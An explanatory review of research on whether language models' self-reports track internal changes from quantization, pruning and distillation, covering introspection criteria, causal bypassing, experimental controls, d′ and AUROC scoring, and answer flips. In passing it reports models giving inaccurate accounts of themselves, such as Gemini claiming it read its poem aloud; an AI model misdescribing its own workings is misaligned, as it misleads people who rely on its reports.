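# Do language models' self-reports change when their internals are altered by pruning, quantization or distillation?

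## Self-reports and the three ways of compressing a model

The language model Llama 3.1 8B consists of about eight billion learned numbers, each normally stored in 16 bits. To run it on a cheaper machine, an engineer can round those numbers to 4 bits each. The rounding makes no visible difference to the answers to many everyday questions. For example, the original and the 4-bit copy both give Paris as the capital of France. But if someone asks each of them whether anything about it has changed, the right answer is no for the original and yes for the copy.

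In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) gave the same prompts to the 16-bit originals of four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and to their 8-bit and 4-bit copies. (Anosognosia is a neurological condition in which patients do not recognize their own impairments.) One prompt put the odds of a modification at 50 percent and offered two options, one of which read "Some internal modification has been applied". Because the wording was the same for every copy, a copy could do better than guessing only if the rounding itself somehow affected its reply. They also collected answers to ordinary questions from all three versions, and some of those answers were identical word for word.

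The general question is whether a model's statements about itself change when its internals do. A self-report is any statement by a model about itself. An internal change is an alteration of the model's weights (the learned numbers), its arithmetic, or its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), made while the prompt stays the same. A self-report *tracks* such a change if it changes because of it, in a way that fits what changed. Research on the question deals with five kinds of self-report:

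- Condition: how the model is built or running, for instance its numerical precision, or whether anyone has modified it.
- Confidence: how certain it is of an answer, in words or as a percentage.
- Reasons: why it gave the answer it gave. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, study two forms of these, explanations in ordinary prose and "counterfactual examples", in which the model makes a small edit to an input that should reverse its own verdict.
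- Identity: which model it is and who made it.
- Momentary state: what is going on inside it during the conversation. *Steering Awareness* (2025), for example, examines whether models can detect a concept that researchers have added to their activations.

A self-report can be correct without drawing on anything inside the model at the time. For example, a model may name its maker correctly just because the name appeared many times in its training text. Bit width is harder to learn that way, because the same model may run at 16 bits on one machine and 4 on another, and text written beforehand can't establish which is in use.

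### How a transformer produces its next word

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls what flows through the stack the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any point the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

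Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody. To continue with "Mary", the network has to carry that name forward to the end of the sentence, which it does mostly through a small set of heads. The other main component, the feed-forward or MLP layer, works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into next-token probabilities. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

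Training sets a model's weights, which then stay the same across prompts, while the activations, including the residual stream, depend on the text. Changing the weights changes the activations for almost any prompt, but it may not change the words the model produces. For example, if the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and the compressed copy gives it 0.91, both output "Paris" when the most likely token is always chosen.

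A language model produces self-reports the same way it produces other text. When asked about its bit width, it computes probabilities for "4-bit" and "16-bit" just as it does for the names of cities, and no separate mechanism measures the weights and feeds the result into the answer. Still, as Elhage and colleagues note, information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. A trace that rounding leaves in an early layer could therefore survive to the last one, though it might not affect the model's answer.

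### Quantization

Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, *OneComp*, 2026).

The simplest schemes use a grid of evenly spaced values. The symmetric 4-bit grid has fifteen points, corresponding to the integers from −7 to 7. Four bits could also hold −8, but Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, leave out the extra negative value because they found that the lopsided range biases training in 8-bit arithmetic. The spacing of the grid, called the scale, is the largest absolute weight divided by 7. The software divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to an integer and stores it. When the model runs, the software multiplies the integer by the scale to get an approximate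 weight back.

Take the four weights 0.73, −0.21, 0.08 and −0.70. The largest is 0.73, so the scale is 0.73/7, or about 0.104.

| Original weight | Divided by scale | Stored integer | Converted back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.730 | 0.000 |
| −0.21 | −2.01 | −2 | −0.209 | +0.001 |
| 0.08 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.104 | +0.024 |
| −0.70 | −6.71 | −7 | −0.730 | −0.030 |

No error can exceed half the scale, here 0.052. In proportion, though, the small weight fares badly: 0.08 has grown by 30 percent.

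How much this matters depends on the activations, because a layer multiplies its weights by the incoming activations and adds up the products. If all four activations equal 1, the sum barely changes, from −0.100 to −0.104. If the third activation is 10 and the others are still 1, the sum changes from 0.62 to 0.83.

Three rounding methods recur in the experiments on self-reports. Round-to-nearest, which the table uses, moves each weight to the closest grid point and ignores the activations. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds the weights in order and, after each step, adjusts those not yet rounded to keep the layer's output on sample text close to the original. AWQ (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses the size of the activations to find the small share of weights that matter most, then scales these up before rounding to reduce their relative error.

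The same model at the same bit width can thus end up with different errors. Engineers give each group of consecutive weights, commonly 128, its own scale rather than using one for the whole matrix. Changing the group size also changes the errors, because it shifts the grid. A model can therefore have many slightly different 4-bit copies, which matters when researchers ask whether a model that can report one kind of quantization can report another.

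All three methods work on a model that has already been trained. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it, but this takes much more compute. The three methods also leave the activations at 16 bits, while other schemes round those too.

### Pruning

Pruning permanently removes parts of a network. In *unstructured* pruning, engineers set the individual weights that seem to contribute least to zero. The crudest rule is to drop the weights closest to zero. Removing half of the four weights above this way would leave 0.73, 0, 0 and −0.70. A large third activation would again cause an error, because losing the weight of 0.08 would take 0.8 off the sum. Semi-structured pruning fixes the pattern of zeros in advance, typically two in every block of four, which some graphics chips can exploit.

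*Structured* pruning removes whole units such as attention heads, channels or layers. This makes the matrices smaller, so they run faster on ordinary hardware. But *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of pruning, quantization and distillation, reports that removing such units in a single step damages performance so much that unstructured and semi-structured pruning have become more common.

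Pruning is a blunter change than rounding because it sets a weight to zero, however large it was. The two sometimes have the same effect. In the worked example, rounding would also have set any weight smaller than 0.052 to zero.

### Distillation

In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces outputs for many prompts, and a "student" model, usually smaller, learns to imitate them. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities or from its text.

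Probabilities carry more information than a single answer. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.07. Training pushes the student toward both figures, so the student also learns which wrong answer is most likely. Many recipes first soften the teacher's probabilities, which means flattening them so that the small ones count for more. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) defines distillation in terms of such softened outputs. Mismatch is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum, over all tokens, of p × log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. It is zero when the two agree everywhere. *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this measure with Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher. It loads the teacher in 8-bit form to save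 memory, so even one experiment can combine distillation with quantization.

Distillation from text is simpler. The teacher model generates answers and the student model learns to predict them token by token, which requires no access to the teacher's weights or probabilities.

Quantization and pruning alter an existing network, so a researcher can compare what it says about itself before and after the change. Distillation trains a different network, the student, to imitate a teacher, so it does not allow the same comparison. The student's statements about itself may also be imitations of statements that were true of the teacher. For example, if a teacher with eight billion weights regularly mentions that number in its answers, a student with four billion could learn to repeat it.

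Some students inherit part of their teacher's weights and also train on its outputs. Von Rad and colleagues describe a common procedure in which engineers prune the teacher and then use the pruned copy as the student. The Minitron models in their comparison were made this way, from versions of Llama 3.1 8B with half the depth or width cut away.

### Probes, ablation, steering and adapters

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a known property from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and compares totals. The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). *LPASS* (2025) describes the typical practice of placing a probe after every layer to see where in the network the property shows up. Probes detect information without showing that the network uses it, a limitation listed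 in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). Even if a probe can separate 4-bit from 16-bit activations, that does not show whether the model could report the difference.

*Ablation* switches off a component, or a direction in the activations, to see what depends on it. Gupta and colleagues set the outputs of chosen attention heads to zero and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell. Pruning a head uses the same arithmetic, but the purpose of ablation is diagnosis. Other components can make up for part of the loss, so a small drop does not prove that the head contributed little.

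*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the weights. It replaces h with h + αv, where h is the stream at some layer, v is the vector and α is the strength. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the vector is the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common later variant, which averages the activations over each of two groups of examples and subtracts one average from the other. If the output changes, the vector had a causal effect, but how it produced that effect can remain unclear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that one vector may disturb several features at once.

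A *LoRA adapter* is a small set of trainable weights that an engineer adds to a frozen model. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 16, as Izawa and colleagues used, consists of two thin matrices with 131,072 weights in total. Their product is scaled and added to the original matrix. Engineers can therefore use adapters to train a model to answer questions about itself with few resources, but attaching an adapter also changes the model's internals.

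## When a self-report counts as tracking an internal change

A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B may correctly say that it has been modified, but only because it gives that answer whenever anyone asks. The 16-bit original may give the same answer. Researchers have therefore proposed several conditions, besides being true, that a self-report must meet to count as tracking an internal change.

### Criteria for introspection

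Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state:

- Accuracy: the description is true. Models sometimes fail even this, for instance by claiming knowledge they lack.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly call itself a transformer just because its training taught it to, and that statement is accurate but ungrounded.
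- Internality: the causal path runs inside the network and not through text the model has already produced. A model that researchers have steered to obsess about one concept may identify the obsession after a few sentences by reading them back, which does not count.
- Metacognitive representation: something in the network represents the fact about its state before or while the model reports it.

Lindsey motivates the last criterion with a thought experiment. Researchers stimulate neurons that make the word "love" more likely and ask the model what it is thinking about. The model starts with an ordinary opening, "I am thinking about", and adds "love" because that is the most likely next word. The statement is true and depends on the stimulation, but the network had no representation of its own state before it produced the word. It is better to ask whether the model notices any unexpected thought,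 because the stimulation does not favor the word "yes". Lindsey grants that answers to this question give only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a weaker criterion: a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. They apply this to two conversations with Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then said its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times. The model could not have done that, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating what human writers say. In the other, they asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. At a low setting, the model described its recent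 replies as consistent and unsurprising, and correctly inferred a low temperature. At a high setting, it got the answer wrong. They accept the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, although the causal path from the temperature to the answer runs through the model's own text.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that Comșa and Shanahan's definition is too permissive, because a human reader could draw the same inference from the same text and because strange causal routes could also satisfy the definition. The disagreement matters for compressed models because heavy quantization can garble a model's answers. A model that reads its own garbled answer and concludes that something is wrong with itself would satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's definition but fail Lindsey's internality criterion.

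Even when a self-report responds to an internal change, the mechanism behind it may be very simple. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector passes a threshold. The rule could detect interventions reliably without monitoring anything as a state of the model. They therefore require two things for introspection in a strong sense. The model must have privileged access, meaning that the report depends on information that is not in the input, and it must have a second-order representation of its own processing.

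Šekrst (2026) states explicitly in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a self-report has to be about the system that produces it. A distilled student that repeats its teacher's self-descriptions would not meet this condition.

Tracking requires only part of this, because an internal change can affect the report by any route. A report can therefore track a change without being grounded in the state it describes.

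### Causal bypassing

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, named this gap causal bypassing. It occurs when an intervention changes a model's state and also leads the model to report the new state correctly, but the report does not depend on the state. For example, if researchers fine-tune a model to choose risky options and it later describes itself as risk-seeking, the description is accurate. But the fine-tuning may have changed the model's choices and its self-description separately. In that case, the model would still call itself risk-seeking if someone removed only its preference for risk.

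*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* compares a model's self-reports to dialogue it writes for Spider-Man. Spider-Man's stated values will agree with his choices because both come from what the model knows about the character, so the model does not have to examine itself to make them match. It may write the AI assistant's lines in the same way. Morris and Plunkett think this matters in practice because stored self-knowledge may fail in situations that training did not cover, whereas a report that depends on the model's internal state can change with that state.

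They originally thought that one experiment avoided the problem. Lindsey had added vectors for particular concepts, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A vector for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of injection, so it seemed unable to produce a "yes" directly. A commenter on their post objected that steering might incline a model to bring up the concept, and answering "yes" would give it a chance to do so. According to a reply in the same discussion, Lindsey then changed the prompt so that the model could also talk about a concept of its choice after answering "no", and got similar results. That weakens the objection, though the commenter still wanted more experiments.

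Training a model to report on itself can also produce bypassing. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) fine-tuned models to report internal signals. Their reports followed a signal well when it varied naturally, but poorly when the researchers changed it directly. The models had evidently learned to use something that usually accompanies the signal rather than the signal itself. Including these direct changes in the training removed most of the bypassing.

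Quantization is especially prone to changing a self-report without the model detecting any internal change, because it alters the whole network, including the layers that produce the report. If rounding happens to make "yes" slightly more likely as an answer to any question, the 4-bit copy will be more likely to answer, correctly, that it has been modified. Another rounding method might favor "no" instead. Researchers can check for this bias by testing several rounding methods and including questions whose correct answer is "no".

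### The argument from unchanged reports

The opposite result, a report that stays the same, seems easier to interpret. The natural argument goes like this:

1. The original model and the altered copy differ internally.
2. In their other behavior they are the same.
3. A report grounded in the altered state would differ between them.
4. The report does not differ.
5. So the report is not grounded in that state.

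The deduction holds even if the two versions differ in other behavior. If their self-reports differ, matching behavior elsewhere makes it unlikely that the altered copy inferred its condition from its own bad answers. "Behavior" here has to exclude self-reports, because otherwise two versions that behaved the same would give the same self-reports by definition, and there would be nothing to test. Researchers therefore have to compare the versions on ordinary questions, without requiring their self-reports to match.

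Even on ordinary questions, an altered model can match the original more or less closely. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, never pools runs of quantized and full-precision models, on the grounds that quantization changes the activations under study and can shift behavior in ways that don't show up in task accuracy.

The internal change has to affect what the report describes. Rounding changes most of a model's weights but not who made it, so a 4-bit copy of Llama should still name Meta as its maker. The size of the change also matters. In the earlier example, the two versions gave "Paris" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.91, and "very sure" is a fair description of both. An unchanged statement of confidence counts against grounding only if the underlying confidence has changed too much for the same wording to fit.

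A grounded report may also respond only within a certain range. A car's fuel warning light depends on the fuel level, yet it is off both when the tank is full and when it is half full. Similarly, a model's report might respond to rounding at 2 bits but not at 8. An unchanged report rules out dependence at the strength tested but provides little evidence about larger changes.

Whether a self-report counts as unchanged depends on how finely the researcher measures it. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the most likely answer is still "no". Ferrara's study includes a model whose stated confidence varied while its yes-or-no answer stayed the same.

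Finally, the conclusion applies only to what the model says, not to what its activations contain. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave versions of the open model OLMo 3 nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations at one of them, and asked which sentence had changed. They also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the activations at the end of the prompt. At an early stage of training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the 32-billion-parameter model was right 11.1 percent of the time, which is chance. The early model's activations therefore contained the information, but the model did not report it. In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1 percent and the model 89.6 percent. The finished model's score fell to 37.7 percent when the researchers injected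 the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, so it is risky to infer a general inability from one setting.

### Permanent and passing changes

The duration of a change may affect whether a model can report it. When researchers inject a vector into one of nine sentences, the other eight provide a contrast, and attention heads can combine information from the altered and unaltered tokens. Quantization and pruning affect every token from the first one on, so nothing in the conversation reflects how the original model would have run.

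This is inferred from how transformers work, not shown by experiment, and there may be an exception. Training might leave a network with some record of what its activations normally look like. Lindsey has suggested that models may contain a mechanism that responds when activations depart from the values expected in a given context. Such a mechanism could in principle react to a permanent change, although rounding would alter the mechanism too. Applying a steering vector from the first token to the last would be a useful intermediate case, because it leaves no unsteered part of the conversation for contrast but keeps the weights intact.

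### The substitution argument in consciousness science

Consciousness researchers have long argued about systems that differ internally but give the same reports. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) criticizes theories that tie consciousness to a system's causal structure. Integrated information theory, for example, counts a system as conscious only if a number assigned to it, φ, is above zero. By this measure, a network is conscious if it has feedback loops but not if it is purely feedforward.

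Doerig and colleagues argue from four premises that causal structure theories are either false or beyond scientific testing. First, science relies on physical measurements, which in consciousness research rest on people's reports of their experience. Second, for any network with feedback, there is a feedforward network with the same input–output function. Third, no experiment can tell the two apart without examining their internal workings. Fourth, researchers can't treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because its relation to consciousness is what they are trying to explain. Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The patient still praises the sound of the rain exactly as before, so no evidence would support a theory that implies she doesn't experience it.

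*Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) considers theories that use internal data to predict what a system experiences. An experimenter tests such a theory by inferring the experience from the system's reports, and a mismatch between prediction and inference counts against the theory. If a second system gives the same reports but has internals for which the theory predicts an incompatible experience, the inference stays the same while the prediction changes, so at least one of the two systems produces a mismatch. If internal data can vary independently of reports, such a second system exists for every possible report. Then either all inferences from reports are wrong or the theory is already false. Artificial neural networks are one of the paper's main examples, since an engineer can add nodes or change hidden connections and keep the output nearly the same. A theory can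 avoid the problem by defining consciousness in terms of what the system can report, but then no possible data could refute it.

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, applies the dilemma to language models. Because their weights do not change during use, they are close to systems such as giant lookup tables, which could give the same outputs but would not be conscious under any informative theory. Hoel concludes that current language models are not conscious.

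*When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) objects that the unfolding argument would also rule out functionalism, the view that mental states depend on the processing that leads to behavior, because different algorithms can produce the same behavior. It cites the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary robot Blockhead, which behaves like a person by looking up every response in a vast table. Because of what goes on inside Blockhead, most functionalists deny that it is intelligent. The paper therefore proposes admitting neural and first-person evidence, and testing theories on humans before applying them to very different systems. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) argues that the substitutions the unfolding argument requires do not exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the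 unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) defends the argument. It contends that integrated information theory cuts consciousness off from everything measurable, and so undermines trust in the first-person reports on which the theory's own axioms rest.

Compression experiments avoid the dilemma because researchers can determine the model's state without its report. Kleiner and Hoel make a similar point about temperature, which a physicist can measure with a thermometer, independently of any data on the motion of molecules. An engineer can likewise look up a model's bit width and compare it with the model's self-report.

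A self-report can track compression only because compression changes the model's input–output function. If a compressed copy had exactly the same function as the original, it would give the same self-reports, and any answer about bit width would be wrong for at least one of them.

### Four combinations of state and report

In an experiment the state may or may not change, and so may the report.

| State | Report | Example | Interpretation |
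|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Lindsey injects a concept, and Claude Opus 4.1 reports an injected thought and names it | Possible tracking |
| Changed | Unchanged | The early OLMo model of Rubin and colleagues does no better than chance at finding the altered sentence | No sign of tracking at this setting |
| Unchanged | Changed | Models tested by Singh and colleagues report an injection that never happened | The report responds to something else |
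| Unchanged | Unchanged | An unaltered model says "no change" every time | Correct, but a model that always says this would do the same |

In what Singh and colleagues call a "gaslight" condition, they pushed the model toward a concept through the prompt alone and left its activations untouched. Four open-weight models often misclassified these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish prompting from injection. Šekrst tested small OLMo 2 and Pythia models and found that self-descriptions can also change with the format of a prompt. Leaving out the markers that normally show whose turn it is to speak changed what the trained models said about themselves more than any rewording of the question did.

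A model that says "altered" at random will eventually produce all four combinations of report and actual state, so researchers need many runs and suitable comparisons to show that a model's reports track internal changes.

### Controls

The most basic comparison is the sham run, in which researchers question the model as usual but alter nothing. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) shows why this comparison matters. Steering Llama 3.1 8B made it more likely to answer yes to any question, so it seemed able to detect the steering. Rubin and colleagues avoided that bias by asking which of several sentences had changed, though a model may still prefer certain sentence numbers.

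A sham run does not show whether the model is reporting the particular disturbance that researchers introduced or would report any disturbance. Ferrara therefore adds random disturbances that have the same effect on the model's output as the real intervention. Earlier studies typically matched only the length of the injected vector. Matching length alone is too weak a control, because a random direction tends to miss the directions that the network uses and so does less damage at the same length.

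The third control is a text-only observer, a separate, unaltered model that sees only what the altered model wrote. If the observer can tell from the text that something is wrong, the altered model could have done the same by reading its own output. The altered model's report must therefore be more accurate than the observer's guess to count as evidence that it draws on anything beyond that text.

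All three can be adapted to quantization. The sham run would be to ask the 16-bit original the same question. The damage-matched control would be a copy with enough random noise added to its weights to lower its accuracy as much as quantization does. For the observer, researchers could show the original the 4-bit copy's answers and ask it whether the model that wrote them had been altered.

A report can beat all three controls simply because the altered activations push the model directly toward certain words. Ferrara calls this "first-order leakage" and contrasts it with "second-order access", where one part of the computation reads the state of another. Behavior alone can't fully separate the two, but varying the strength of the intervention helps. Ferrara's method weakens the intervention step by step and estimates how much detection would remain as its effect on the output approaches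 zero. Any detection that remains can't come from the model reading its own degraded text. For quantization, testing a range of bit widths could serve the same purpose.

### Scoring yes-or-no reports

Two numbers summarize a model's yes-or-no reports: the hit rate H, which is the share of altered runs on which it says "altered", and the false-alarm rate F, the share of sham runs on which it says the same. The sensitivity index d′, which comes from research on human perception, is

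d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. If the two rates are equal, d′ is zero, so a model that always outputs "altered" scores zero even though it flags every alteration.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting as half. With yes-or-no answers, the altered run scores higher only if the model says "altered" there and "unaltered" on the sham, which has probability H(1 − F). The two runs tie with probability HF + (1 − H)(1 − F). Adding half of the second expression to the first gives

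AUROC = (1 + H − F)/2.

Suppose one model outputs "altered" on 90 percent of altered runs and 88 percent of shams. Its d′ is 1.28 − 1.17, or about 0.11, and its AUROC is 0.51, barely above chance. A second model outputs "altered" on only 60 percent of altered runs but on 5 percent of shams. It misses more alterations but distinguishes altered runs from shams much better, with a d′ of 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.90, and an AUROC of 0.775.

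d′ and AUROC can lead to different conclusions about how good a detector is, because d′ is meant to correct for a general reluctance to say "yes". A model with a hit rate of 83 percent and a false-alarm rate of 17 percent has a d′ of about 1.91, almost the same as the cautious model's, but its AUROC is 0.83.

The number of runs matters too. With 100 altered runs and 100 shams, the gap between 90 and 88 percent has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. But failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. Ferrara addresses this with an equivalence test, which calculates the largest effect still consistent with the data, in this case an AUROC 0.15 percentage points above chance.

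## How far behavior survives compression and what changes beneath it

The argument from unchanged reports depends on a compressed copy answering ordinary questions the way the original does. Engineers usually check this by comparing the two versions' accuracy on a benchmark, but equal accuracy is weak evidence because the versions can get different questions right.

### Answer flips

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After quantization, five of its correct answers become wrong and five of its wrong answers become correct:

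| | Copy correct | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original correct | 75 | 5 |
| Original wrong | 5 | 15 |

The copy also scores 80 percent, but ten answers have changed. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called such changes *flips* in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They didn't count switches from one wrong option to another. Including these would have raised their totals on multiple-choice tests by 20 to 40 percent.

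Two versions of a model can have equal accuracy even with many more flips than this. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove a general bound on the share of questions that both versions get right. If both score 80 percent, that share can be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent. At 60 percent, 40 percent of the answers would have flipped between right and wrong.

Dutta and colleagues counted flips on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The table shows their results for two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, compressed with GPTQ and with the bitsandbytes library.

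| Compression | 7B: accuracy change (points) | 7B: flips | 70B: accuracy change (points) | 70B: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights, 16-bit activations (GPTQ) | +0.08 | 0.6% | −0.01 | 0.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations (bitsandbytes) | −0.30 | 4.2% | −0.55 | 3.3% |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations (GPTQ) | −0.58 | 8.3% | −0.45 | 4.3% |
| 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | −1.51 | 10.7% | −0.78 | 5.7% |

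Flips were more common on harder tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of the 70B model scored 44.2 percent and the original scored 43.3 percent, although 18.3 percent of the copy's answers had flipped.

Gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising because three of the four options on each question are wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's most probable answer and the next most probable. On MMLU, the 70B model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding shifts the probabilities slightly, so it changes answers with small margins more often than those with large ones. The 4-bit bitsandbytes copy changed 5.0 percent of the correct answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones. Per 100 questions, it lost about 3.2 correct answers and gained 2.4.

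A self-report can flip for the same reason. If the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.49 and "no" 0.51 when asked whether it has been modified, almost any disturbance could reverse the answer.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) ran 19 models and 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of them over the same text, and counted how often the most likely next token changed, or "flipped". The flip rate closely followed the *total variation* between the original's and the copy's probabilities, which is half the sum of |p − q| over all tokens, where p and q are the probabilities the two models give a token. For example, if "Paris" falls from 0.95 to 0.91 and other tokens gain that 0.04, the total variation is 0.04. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, so when total variation averages 0.04 over a text, the top token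 changes at about 4 percent of positions.

This held for rounding, pruning, layer removal and random noise alike. But similar numbers of flips can come with very different changes in accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B that had nearly the same flip rate on GSM8K. Removing the weights closest to zero had lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while a method called Wanda, which also takes the activations into account, had raised it by 4.8. Researchers who want to match two versions on behavior therefore need to measure both accuracy and flips.

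### Damage and repair inside the network

A copy's output may also stay the same because one part of the network compensates for damage to another. Gupta and colleagues measured this with their sentences about Mary and John. They subtracted the model's raw score for "John" from its raw score for "Mary" before the scores were converted to probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate how much each attention head adds directly to this difference.

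They defined damage as the direct contribution that the compressed or ablated heads lose, harm as the drop in the final difference, and repair as damage minus harm. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, they applied 4-bit rounding to the weights of the ten most important retrieval heads, which carry the name forward. These heads lost 1.70 units of direct contribution, but the final difference fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the network repaired 1.16 units, or about two thirds of the damage. They deliberately used crude rounding, so the figures illustrate repair rather than the usual effect of 4-bit weights.

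Most of the repair came from two responses. First, copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the score of a name the network is about to repeat, lower it less when the retrieval heads send a weaker signal. Second, other heads and MLP layers contribute more than before. McGrath and colleagues described a response of this kind in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. Neither response requires retraining, because later layers compute their output from the residual stream. When an earlier head stops contributing, their input changes, and so does their output in the same run.

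When Gupta and colleagues silenced ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the network repaired 0.97 units of the damage. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of those units, and the remaining heads and layers for 0.51. To test whether such responses protect the answer, they damaged the retrieval heads in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, then held the heads that normally respond at their usual output. Preventing this response raised the harm from 0.58 to 0.88 units.

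Repair was much weaker in large models. When each model took 0.5 units of damage, the 410-million-parameter model repaired slightly more than all of it, while 0.38 units reached the output of the 12-billion-parameter model. After 4-bit rounding of the retrieval heads, 55 percent of the damage reached the output in the smaller model and 91 percent in the larger. In another family, OPT, the share was 41 percent at 125 million parameters and 98 percent at 6.7 billion. Pruning half of the heads gave a less clear result. Repair declined with model size when the pruned heads happened to include many retrieval heads, but showed no steady trend when the researchers chose heads at random.

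This seems to conflict with the table above, where the 70B model has fewer flips than the 7B model, but the two studies made different comparisons. Gupta and colleagues compared models at equal damage to a single circuit, while Dutta and colleagues compared them at equal bit width, and the same rounding may do less damage in a larger model. Gupta and colleagues also studied only one task and left the copy-suppression heads intact, whereas compressing a whole model would alter those heads too.

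Because of repair, two versions of a model can give the same answer even when their heads contribute quite different amounts to it. Repair also makes an unchanged self-report harder to interpret, because the report may depend on heads that rounding has weakened, with other components compensating.

### What pruning does to longer answers

A compressed model has little opportunity to make errors when it outputs a single token. The effects of pruning are easy to see in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

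In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models*, Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026) removed 20 percent of the weights in the linear layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On the easy problems of GSM8K, accuracy fell only from 87.6 to 85.7 percent, but the average chain of thought grew from 386 to 799 tokens. Almost all the added text came from completed attempts. On the much harder AIME competition problems, the reasoning grew by 25 percent and accuracy dropped from 49.5 to 35.5 percent.

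With heavier pruning, the model often fails to stop. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, set 50 to 70 percent of the weights to zero in several models, including the one Jing and colleagues used, and allowed 16,384 tokens per attempt. On MATH-500 benchmark problems that the unpruned 7B model had solved, the pruned model failed to finish 3.8 percent of attempts at 50 percent sparsity and 16.8 percent at 60 percent sparsity. The share of attempts that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent.

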